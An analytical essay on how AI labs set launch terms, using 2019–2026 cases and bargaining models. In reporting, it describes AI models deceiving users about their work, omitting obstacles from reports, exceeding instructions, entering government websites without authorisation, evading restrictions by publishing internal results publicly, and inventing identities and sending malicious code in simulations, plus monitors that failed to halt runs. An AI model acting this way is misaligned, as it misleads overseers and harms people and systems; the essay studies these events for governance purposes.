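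Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* quotes Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, who promoted the model by calling its capabilities phenomenal and also argued for caution by stressing that OpenAI's bar for an open release was high. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced its Kimi K2 model the same week, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hurry, though it might also have been a reason to take longer and release something better. There is no good evidence that anyone at OpenAI fought over the date.

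OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss, on 5 August, 25 days after the second delay. It also published a study in which its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and computer security. The model still did not reach the High threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. The study addressed the danger Altman had given as the reason for waiting, and the launch followed this reassuring result. A company acting as one careful decision-maker would behave this way, as would a divided company whose safety staff had demanded the test, but explaining the delay doesn't require assuming such a demand.

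### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to everyone. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits.

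The announcement combined two common forms of compromise, a limited group of first users and a pledge of money. Anthropic's sales staff may well have wanted to offer the model to every customer, but that is a guess based on their job titles. The safety side's preference is just as hard to know. Someone who believes that defenders need a head start would want a narrow release to defenders, and would be disappointed if Anthropic had kept the model to itself. If the safety side held that view, it got everything it wanted, even though the result looks like a compromise.

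A shortage of chips or a wish for publicity could also explain the limited access. Mills reported leaked worries from Anthropic employees, but these were about unreleased models in general, not the terms chosen in April.

Anthropic opened a Mythos model to the public two months later, but the government made some of the later decisions for the company. The Decoder reported that US officials had pulled Fable 5, one of Anthropic's Mythos-class models, off the market, and that OpenAI had at first limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a few partners "at the explicit direction of the US government". OpenAI complained publicly that this kind of process kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including defenders.

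At launch, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview were both available only to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI objected to the restriction on its model, while Anthropic presented its own as a choice. If OpenAI had not objected publicly, outsiders might have mistaken the limit on GPT-5.6 Sol for a compromise between the company's sales and safety staff.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

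A dispute over military use provides better evidence. Early in 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. That night, Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

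OpenAI said its agreement ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language it published permitted all lawful purposes, and barred the models from directing weapons independently only where law, regulation or the department's own policy required human control. The agreement could look to military officials like the freedom they had asked Anthropic for, and to OpenAI's staff like the limits Anthropic had defended.

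Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had already signed an open letter asking their leaders to stand with Anthropic on surveillance and autonomous killing. The opposing pressure came from a large government customer and an executive who wanted an agreement quickly. Consumers also reacted, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart that weekend.

On 2 March Altman admitted that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement, which had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The company added language barring intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the system without a further change to the contract.

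Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and hardware work, resigned on 7 March. Kalinowski wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got", and later said the main objection was to how OpenAI made the decision, announcing the military deal before defining the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the agreement made its limits clear and left a workable path for responsible military use.

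The tighter wording came five days before Kalinowski resigned, so the resignation could have influenced the wording only if Altman knew about it in advance. The resignation is still good evidence that a senior employee objected strongly enough to leave, and that the revision did not settle the objection.

The revision is more useful for testing the bargaining explanation. The models were no more dangerous on 2 March than on 27 February, but more people had complained, and Altman changed the terms. He would have had little reason to do so if he had weighed everything carefully the first time. This supports the view that OpenAI was conceding to pressure, but it doesn't show that the pressure came from inside the company, because staff, customers and critics all objected over the same weekend. Altman may also simply have noticed a mistake he had made in a hurry.

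### The week of tests before GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that could handle text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to keep the launch date, and quoted a source who said, "We basically failed at the process." The Post's sources also said the company sent invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

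A member of OpenAI's preparedness team was less critical, telling the Post that the team had completed the tests it needed, but under too much time pressure, and that OpenAI was reconsidering how it did them. A company spokesperson denied that anyone had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the teams. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days, and that a later analysis had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed.

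OpenAI's August system card rated the model's persuasion risk medium and its other tested risks low. The company's framework at the time allowed it to release models rated medium. Given the final rating, a longer round of tests would not have stopped the launch, though nobody could be sure of that in May.

What each side wanted is unusually clear in this case. The testers wanted more time, and the company wanted to launch in mid-May, which it did. The bargaining model predicts this result when one side can ignore the other, but an executive deciding alone would have made the same choice if they cared far more about the date than about a second week of tests. The leaks are strong evidence of a conflict, but they don't show which explanation is right.

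The commercial side didn't win on everything, either. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May without its most striking feature, a voice mode that could talk almost like a person. In June it postponed the feature's first trial by a month, saying it needed to improve how the model detected and refused certain content and to prepare its systems for millions of users. A small group of paying users got the feature at the end of July, and most of the rest got it in the autumn. This part of the launch looks more like a compromise, but OpenAI cited both safety and computing capacity, and either could have been enough to cause the delay.

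### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. Within days, free users of the Gemini app had access too. Google had not yet published a model card, although it and other AI companies had promised governments to report publicly on the abilities and risks of their frontier models.

A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental, had already tested the model for safety, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. The card appeared on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch and two months before general availability. Critics found it short on detail. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments.

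There is no public evidence that anyone at Google argued for holding the model until the card was ready, and the card may have been delayed without any debate. If one team decides when a model is ready for users to try, and another writes safety documents for products that are generally available, the first team can release a model labelled "experimental" while the second still has weeks of work left. This would be an example of what Cyert and March called local rationality. The team may have published the card earlier than planned in response to criticism, or just because it had finished.

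That April, OpenAI similarly released its GPT-4.1 family of models without a system card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). The models outperformed some of the company's existing ones on certain tests, particularly in programming. A spokesperson said there would be no system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", whereas Google had promised to publish a document later. In both cases, the lab chose how to categorize the release, and that choice determined how much the public would learn about its safety. Neither lab had to change its published promises or reject a safety team's request to launch.

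### The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra

The most cautious decision came at the end of September 2026, when OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. On 28 September, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had done so because its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Ray (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed this the same day, after the Wall Street Journal had published the story. The company had cooperated with the newspaper, since its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave the reporter an interview.

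Jain said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. Jain said it was also more likely to proceed with tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. These faults are especially serious together, because a user may not find out that the model has overstepped its instructions.

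The researchers' concerns are on the record, but nobody has described a group at OpenAI that wanted to launch the model anyway. The company did have reasons to launch, since its developer conference was the next day and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, as Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. Jain's own explanation included competing goals. In a statement to journalists that Kobie quotes, Jain said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" and that a model should stay within its task without becoming lazy when it meets an obstacle.

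This is how a single decision-maker talks. It also resembles an acceptable-level rule, in which a model must meet a minimum standard however valuable the launch would be. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". If OpenAI had set that bar in advance, nobody needed to bargain over the outcome in September, although people may have bargained earlier over where to set it.

OpenAI was also under heavy outside pressure. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. Greg Brockman was due at a White House meeting the day after the announcement. A company in that position would not want to launch a model more inclined to exceed its instructions than the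 last one.

Jackson expected some readers to suspect a publicity stunt and thought that suspicion mostly wrong, partly because investors had been responding badly to talk of safety problems. A lab about to sell shares would have taken a risk by advertising a failure.

#### What OpenAI released in its place

On 29 September, a day after confirming that it would withhold the model, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol. The company said that GPT-6.1 Sol came close to GPT-6 Astra's abilities at a fifth of the cost and made fewer factual errors than GPT-6 Sol (Schenck, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*). OpenAI therefore still had a new model to show at its conference. It also kept the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra for use in later versions, so most of the money spent on training was not lost.

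GPT-6 Astra also stayed on sale. On the day OpenAI withheld its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In these simulations, it invented identities to deceive developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. OpenAI's own tests at launch had been more favourable. The institute noted that the model often appeared to know it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets that it had described as real. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra avoided an additional risk but did not reduce the risk from the model already on sale.

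Journalists disagreed about whether OpenAI had "scrapped" the release or "delayed" it. Both words were fair, because GPT-6.1 Astra never came out but GPT-6.2 Astra did, on 17 November. Customers who expected a new Astra in October waited between 17 and 47 days longer, depending on which day OpenAI had planned to release it. The safety side had delayed the product line as a whole by a few weeks.

OpenAI loosened some of its release terms in November and tightened others. It had first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, but it made GPT-6.2 Astra available on the first day to outside developers and several groups of ChatGPT subscribers, including Plus users, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). The company also cut the price and tightened the cybersecurity safeguards, which it warned might get in the way of some legitimate research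 into software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

OpenAI fired three safety researchers between the two decisions. If the firings weakened the safety side, bargaining should have produced looser terms in November. The wider access fits that prediction, but the tighter security safeguards don't. OpenAI also had less reason to stage the release by then, because the public had been using the previous Astra for more than two months.

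The test results are just as mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI said that extra instructions in Codex made these omissions much less common. The omissions are a milder form of the dishonesty that had led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Scores for GPT-6.1 Astra and the new models on the same tests would let readers check whether OpenAI had applied the same standard to both releases.

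### How the cases compare

| Decision | Terms | Evidence of an internal dispute | What happened to the terms | Which account the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Small version public, full model held back | Debates that reportedly ended in consensus | Full release within nine months | A single chooser fits equally well |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Launch on the planned date after about a week of tests | Several staff complained to reporters | Voice mode came later | Clear conflict, but a single chooser fits equally well |
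| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Launch before the model card | None known | Card after three weeks | Too little evidence |
| Open-weight model, 2025 | Two delays | None known | Release after a study of worst-case misuse | A single chooser fits equally well |
| Pentagon agreement, 2026 | Lawful use, with stated limits | A staff letter and Kalinowski's resignation | Tighter wording within three days | Some support for a bargain |
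| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Access for selected organisations | None known about these terms | A Mythos model public in June | Too little evidence |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Model withheld, GPT-6.1 Sol released | Researchers raised concerns, with no known opponent | GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later | A single chooser fits equally well |

Only the Pentagon agreement gives much support to the internal-bargain account, because its terms changed when the pressure on the lab changed, even though the danger was the same. Even in that case, pressure from customers may have mattered more than pressure from staff. For GPT-2, the open-weight model and GPT-6.1 Astra, the lab's stated evidence about risk explains the main decisions well enough without a bargain.

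In the best-documented disputes, over GPT-4o and the Pentagon, the cautious employees lost or got less than they wanted. The launches that look most like compromises, such as Mythos Preview, have left almost no record of a dispute. This counts against the view that launch terms like these usually come from internal conflict, but it doesn't refute it, because satisfied employees seldom talk to reporters.

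## When compromise protects people, when it fails, and what changes the terms

A middle course can be good or bad for the public, whether two departments bargained their way to it or a careful chief executive chose it alone. The result depends on what the lab gets done during any delay or learns from the first few users.

### What a middle course can buy

A lab that gives its cautious staff some of what they ask for may keep more of them. OpenAI lost many in 2024. Fortune (2024) named eight people, including co-founder John Schulman, who left after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in May. Sutskever and Leike had led a team working on how to control future AI systems, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People who leave can criticise the company freely, but they no longer see test results before a launch or have any say in its terms.

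Staff also have to believe the concession will last. When OpenAI brought advertising to ChatGPT in early 2026, it promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing the answers. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned anyway. According to Tech Brew (2026), she feared the promises would soon lapse because the company was "building an economic engine" that would work against them.

Restricting access can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic intended when it offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software. Suppose an imaginary model, Heron, can find 1,000 serious flaws in common programs, and its first users repair 8 percent of the remaining flaws each week. They would repair about 390 in six weeks and 630 in twelve. A six-week head start therefore brings more than half the benefit of a twelve-week one, so a compromise on timing is worth having. The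 compromise is worth much less if attackers already have a similar model, or if hospitals and small firms are slow to install the repairs.

Limited use can also reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which OpenAI let some of its staff use under monitoring. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it published results on a public website after users had told it to share them only inside the company.

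OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

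This is a good example of a small trial proving useful, although OpenAI judged the results itself. The company published its account on 20 July, the day after its monitoring flagged the attack on Hugging Face. It had learned to watch one model closely while testing others without the same protection.

### Iterative deployment and Robinson's objection

OpenAI calls its general approach "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, watching what goes wrong, and using the lessons to make the next one safer. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, experience with weak systems would teach little about the powerful one, so the best preparation was to treat them with exaggerated caution. OpenAI says this is why it held back GPT-2.

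The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, each one practice for the next, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If that is right, the commercial and safety sides have less to argue about, because an early launch brings in both revenue and knowledge. In the multitask model, this is the case where γ is negative and work on one task makes the other easier.

The early record gives some support to OpenAI's case for iterative deployment. After about two years of selling access to its models, OpenAI reported that people often misused them in ways other than those it had feared most, and that it could not have learned this from research alone. Iterative deployment also allows for limited releases. OpenAI expects that it may sometimes have to restrict a model to trusted users, or keep the model to itself and release only the tools the model produces.

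David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He resigned and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) reports that Robinson wanted safeguards closer to those of aviation and nuclear power.

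Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson as saying that OpenAI "has thrived" by trial and error. But according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese-language article *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, he objects that a method which finds faults by running into them guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more powerful.

The disagreement depends largely on how fast a lab learns to prevent serious failures and how fast the damage from a failure grows. Suppose each generation of models teaches OpenAI enough to halve the chance of a serious failure in the next. If the damage from a failure doubles each time, the expected damage stays the same. If the damage triples, the expected damage rises by half with every generation, even though failures become less likely. Nobody has measured either rate. The argument for iterative deployment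 also doesn't hold for a failure so severe that nobody would have a chance to apply its lessons.

Robinson's comparison with nuclear power has a weakness, because nuclear operators and airlines also learned a great deal from accidents. American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. But Robinson was mainly asking for designs that keep accidents small. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as layers of backup and slow planning, so that a single human mistake can't cause a disaster.

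OpenAI says it already does this, and that it took its layered defences from fields including aerospace and nuclear power. Robinson replied that he had never met a colleague there with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down.

He also described a second failure in the summer, after the company had strengthened its defences. The monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but did not shut it down, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. This was better than having no alarm, but it was a long time to leave a model running that might be breaking into something.

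OpenAI answered that it was tightening the security of its research systems and working with more outside testers. A spokesperson said, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company had done so only days earlier, when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that some online commenters were unimpressed for another reason, and one demanded that everyone who leaves an AI company over conscience disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. Disclosure would help readers judge why someone spoke up when they did, but not whether failures are getting bigger.

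A staged release is still trial and error, but its smaller scale limits the damage from faults that appear when customers use the model. It did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal tests of models that OpenAI did not plan to release.

### When the middle is the worst place to stop

Each week of head start helped in the software-flaw example, but other kinds of safety work give no protection until they are finished. Suppose a launch today is worth 12 to a lab and each week of delay reduces that value by 1. Hardening the model against attack takes 8 weeks and is worth 10 when complete, but nothing before then.

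| Delay in weeks | Value of the launch | Value of the hardening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 14 |

If sales wants no delay and the safety team wants 12 weeks, a 6-week compromise is the worst of the three options, because the lab pays for most of the work but launches before any of it protects anyone. If the benefit had instead built up evenly over the 8 weeks, a 6-week delay would have been worth 13.5, close to the best result.

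The example doesn't always favour the safety side. If complete hardening were worth only 7, waiting 8 weeks would give a total of 11, and the lab would do better to launch at once, though waiting 6 weeks would still be the worst option.

If both sides knew the work needed 8 weeks, they would have little reason to settle on 6. Nash's rule picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If neither side had a fallback, it would choose 8 weeks, because any shorter delay leaves the safety side with nothing. A bad compromise like 6 weeks becomes likely when people don't know how long the work will take, or when a chief executive who distrusts both sides' estimates picks the midpoint.

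The two sides could avoid this by agreeing on a condition instead of a date. The lab could promise to launch as soon as the hardening passes a test they have both chosen. Sales would then be unable to give customers a firm date, which may be exactly what those customers want. The two sides could also bargain over something that can be divided more usefully, such as which users get the model first.

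Some safety work may reveal little until it is finished. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests no longer showed that the risk was low, though they didn't show that it was high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. A lab that delayed a launch for only three-quarters of such a trial might learn very little.

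### Thresholds agreed in advance

A lab can reduce these arguments by deciding in advance what will trigger a delay. Before a model exists, no customer is waiting for it and nobody's bonus depends on its launch date, so a strict rule is easier to accept.

Anthropic had this in mind when it wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. It hoped the policy would act as an internal "forcing function" by requiring certain safeguards before new models could launch. Anthropic says this worked at least once. The policy required stronger protection against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, so the company built better filters for its models' inputs and outputs, and switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025.

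The rule worked less well when it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. If crossing one brings expensive safeguards or even a pause, the lab has a reason not to declare it, so a stricter rule can produce less candid reports. GovAI notes this perverse incentive, which Anthropic gave as a reason for changing the policy.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how awkward this became. Under the old policy, a model crossed the threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

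In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Two weeks later, the company replaced the policy and removed that threshold. The new threshold was much higher and applied to a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defined it as either a doubling of the pace of progress, probably because of automation, or a model that could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost.

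The timing looks suspicious because Anthropic raised the threshold just as its models approached the old one. But it had already told the public that it was becoming hard to show its models were below the old threshold.

The February revision also withdrew the implied promise to pause, because Anthropic thought that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe. The company now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved protection against theft by hostile governments, for instance, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

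In exchange, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals and a report on its models' overall risks every three to six months. It calls the goals public targets rather than "hard commitments". By 2 April it had met two of them, which were to start some ambitious security projects and to complete an internal report. Both are easier to achieve than an unprecedented level of security.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, gave the least charitable reading of the revision, calling it "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". She had always had a low opinion of the policy because, in her view, it focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm that chatbots already do.

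Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, disliked the change at first but came to agree with much of it. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause. The old policy contained an escape clause that let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, use the clause and argue that its model added little risk, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because it was honest.

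They still expected it to make the release of a dangerous model more likely. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, but a report that admits to high risk while justifying a launch won't. They also worried that other labs would weaken their own rules without offering as much information in return. In the bargaining model, the old promise raised the safety side's disagreement payoff, because its members could threaten to say publicly that the company had broken its word. The new goals weaken that threat by giving them less to point to.

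OpenAI's framework also has an escape clause, added in April 2025, that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's tracked risks and left it to the company's other policies.

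In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again. It has long said that the framework is designed to be revised, to keep the rules from "ossifying" as safety methods become obsolete. That is a fair reason to change a rule about testing, but a weaker one when the rule is about to delay a product. Outsiders find it hard to tell which kind of change they are seeing unless the lab publishes what the old version would have required.

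Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's rules before leaving the company, made a different criticism. He argued that the problem lay in the company's culture and went deeper than particular rules or new laws. He wrote that staff were so busy sprinting that they seldom had a chance to consider major changes. If he is right, a better-drafted framework would help only a little, because the people applying it would be in a hurry.

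### Separate advocates or one merged team

Another way to change a bargain is to change who works for whom. "Advocates", a 1999 paper by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, gives a reason to keep opposing sides apart and explains why courts and many organisations rely on people who argue for one side.

In their model, a decision-maker sticks with a default unless somebody finds good evidence for changing it in one of two directions. For Heron, the default might be a limited release, and the alternatives a wide release or none. The decision-maker can pay investigators only according to the final decision, not for the quality of their search. If solid evidence turns up on both sides, it cancels out and the default stands, just as if nobody had looked.

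This is a problem for an investigator who has to search on both sides. Suppose each search takes 1 unit of effort and has a 40 percent chance of finding solid evidence, and the investigator gets a bonus whenever the default changes. With one search, the chance of earning the bonus is 40 percent. With two, the investigator earns it only if exactly one search succeeds, and the chance of that is 48 percent. The second search adds only 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be worth at least 12.5 units of effort to justify it.

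Suppose the lab appoints an advocate for each side and pays each one only if that side wins. An advocate wins when their search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which happens 24 percent of the time. An advocate who doesn't search can't win, so a bonus of about 4.2 is enough to motivate each advocate to search.

| Who searches | Chance of a bonus | Smallest bonus that works | Expected pay in total |
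|---|---|---|---|
| One person, both sides | 48% | 12.5 | 6 |
| Two advocates | 24% each | 4.2 each | 2 |

The lab pays three times as much for the same two searches when one person does both. If each search had a 50 percent chance of success, doing a second one would not raise the single investigator's chance of a bonus, so no bonus would be large enough to motivate the second search. An investigator who has found evidence on one side also has a reason to hide any evidence found on the other.

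OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that the safety teams had been placed under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics thought a safety team inside research would find it harder to delay or block a product.

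It was the second such merger in less than two years, and OpenAI had already broken up several safety groups. In May 2024 it disbanded the superalignment team, to which it had pledged 20 percent of its computing power. It disbanded a team that worked on readiness for artificial general intelligence in October 2024, and the mission alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. A safety researcher at OpenAI could reasonably doubt that any particular team would still exist at the end of a long dispute.

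"Advocates" implies that the merger was a mistake if OpenAI judges Glaese mainly by launches, because she would then gain little from making a strong case for waiting. But OpenAI hasn't said how it judges or pays her. The paper's model also leaves out Chen's best argument, which is about access. A separate safety team may have every reason to look for dangers and still miss them, because the researchers who train a model know things about it that nobody has written down. Some of OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' hidden notes before July, but the executives responsible for security did not.

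Dewatripont and Tirole recognised that advocates on each side want to hide evidence that hurts their case. A safety team that must win arguments to survive may withhold a reassuring result, and in time the chief executive will learn to discount what the team says.

The argument over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team is partly about wording. Constantin found no dispute that senior staff in existing teams had taken charge of separate subjects, such as biology and computer security. OpenAI said that its research leaders for these areas, and for AI that improves itself, reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

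Specialists may well make better advocates than generalists, since a biologist can argue with authority about pathogens. But each specialist could find a danger slightly too small to stop a launch, with nobody responsible for adding the dangers together. Under this arrangement, Jain is responsible for doing that.

About two months after the merger, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns, and Jain defended the decision in public. This shows that safety staff who report to a research executive can still help to stop a launch. But the company was under heavy outside pressure at the time, so one case can't show that the merged structure works.

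### Board vetoes

A board that can block a launch changes the bargain even if it never does so. In the earlier example of a dispute over 12 weeks, a safety team that the product team could ignore got no delay. Suppose the safety team can now appeal to a board committee that is equally likely to order the full 12 weeks or an immediate launch. Each side's disagreement payoff is then 6, so they agree on a delay of 6 weeks without an appeal.

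If Heron's hardening takes 8 weeks, however, that change lowers the lab's total from 12 to 6, the worst outcome. This happens when both sides bargain as though every week of testing were equally useful. To get the 8 weeks it needs for hardening, the team needs a committee that would side with it two-thirds of the time. Strengthening the weaker side a little can therefore be worse than leaving it weak, and a board that wants to help should ask what the extra time will accomplish.

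OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the committee and the board of OpenAI's foundation. He is likely to take warnings seriously. Robinson's essay quoted his own warning of a real risk that AI would cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Still, the published accounts of the decision later that month to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra credit researchers and don't mention a committee vote.

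In April 2026, the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors gained the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It must now approve the choice of reviewers, and the company has to brief it regularly. Williams and Freund of GovAI had suggested going further by requiring the board to approve every model above a certain level of capability. They thought this would be a fairly small burden and would make the company more accountable.

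The usual objection is that directors know only what management tells them. A committee that meets for an afternoon can hardly overrule a team that has spent months on a model, unless someone in the company presents the opposing case to the committee.

### Audits and whistleblowers

An internal audit department could do that. Auditors in banks and other large firms check whether the company's controls work, and report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. Jonas Schuett argued in "Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function" (2023) that AI labs should have such departments, and that they could also receive whistleblowers' complaints. He warned that audits slow work down and that senior managers can capture the auditors.

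If OpenAI had had an audit department, the two employees who reportedly warned executives about unmonitored tests could have taken their concerns there too. The auditors might have agreed with the executives, but the board would probably have heard about the problem before July.

Each year, Anthropic has an outside party check whether it has followed its main procedures. An earlier review by the company itself, published in October 2024, found that it had finished one set of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. The second fault is more serious, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that neither fault had put anyone at much risk.

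It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. That may have been sensible, but it also shows a limit of auditing, because a company that is found to have broken a rule can change the rule instead of its conduct.

Whistleblower protection strengthens people who have already lost an argument inside the lab. Anthropic lets staff report possible violations of its safety policy anonymously. In early 2026 it added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something is a violation. This helps because most worries begin as suspicions, and few people will file a formal complaint about a suspicion.

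California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars large AI developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. It also requires an anonymous internal channel for these reports. The law doesn't give employees a general right to take company secrets to a newspaper or another lab.

That limit matters for the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, agreed that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he thought everything depended on the kind of information, and that OpenAI had not said enough to justify such a drastic step. Without knowing what the researchers shared and with whom, outsiders can't tell whether the law would have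 protected them.

Even good whistleblower protections don't cover most disputes, because a whistleblower needs something to report, such as a broken rule or a hidden danger. A researcher who only disagrees with the decision to test Heron for six weeks instead of eight has nothing like that to report.

### Insurance and law

Insurance could put a price on that disagreement. In the earlier example, launching Heron three weeks early earned an extra $60 million but added a 1 in 100 chance of $5 billion in damage to others. An insurer covering all the damage would have to raise its premium by $50 million to break even, or by $65 million with a 30 percent margin. At the higher premium, the early launch would lose $5 million, so the product manager would have a financial reason to wait even if they didn't care about harm to strangers.

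If the policy pays no more than $500 million, the extra premium falls to $6.5 million and the early launch is profitable again. Insurers are reluctant to cover unlimited damage from a technology with such a short record. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. An insurer would also need to know the 1 in 100 figure, and the lab's own staff can't agree on it.

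The United States has required nuclear operators to carry insurance since 1957, so Robinson's comparison extends to this remedy too. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't require them to carry insurance. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. In Europe, a code of practice under the AI Act calls for developers to report on the safety and security of their models.

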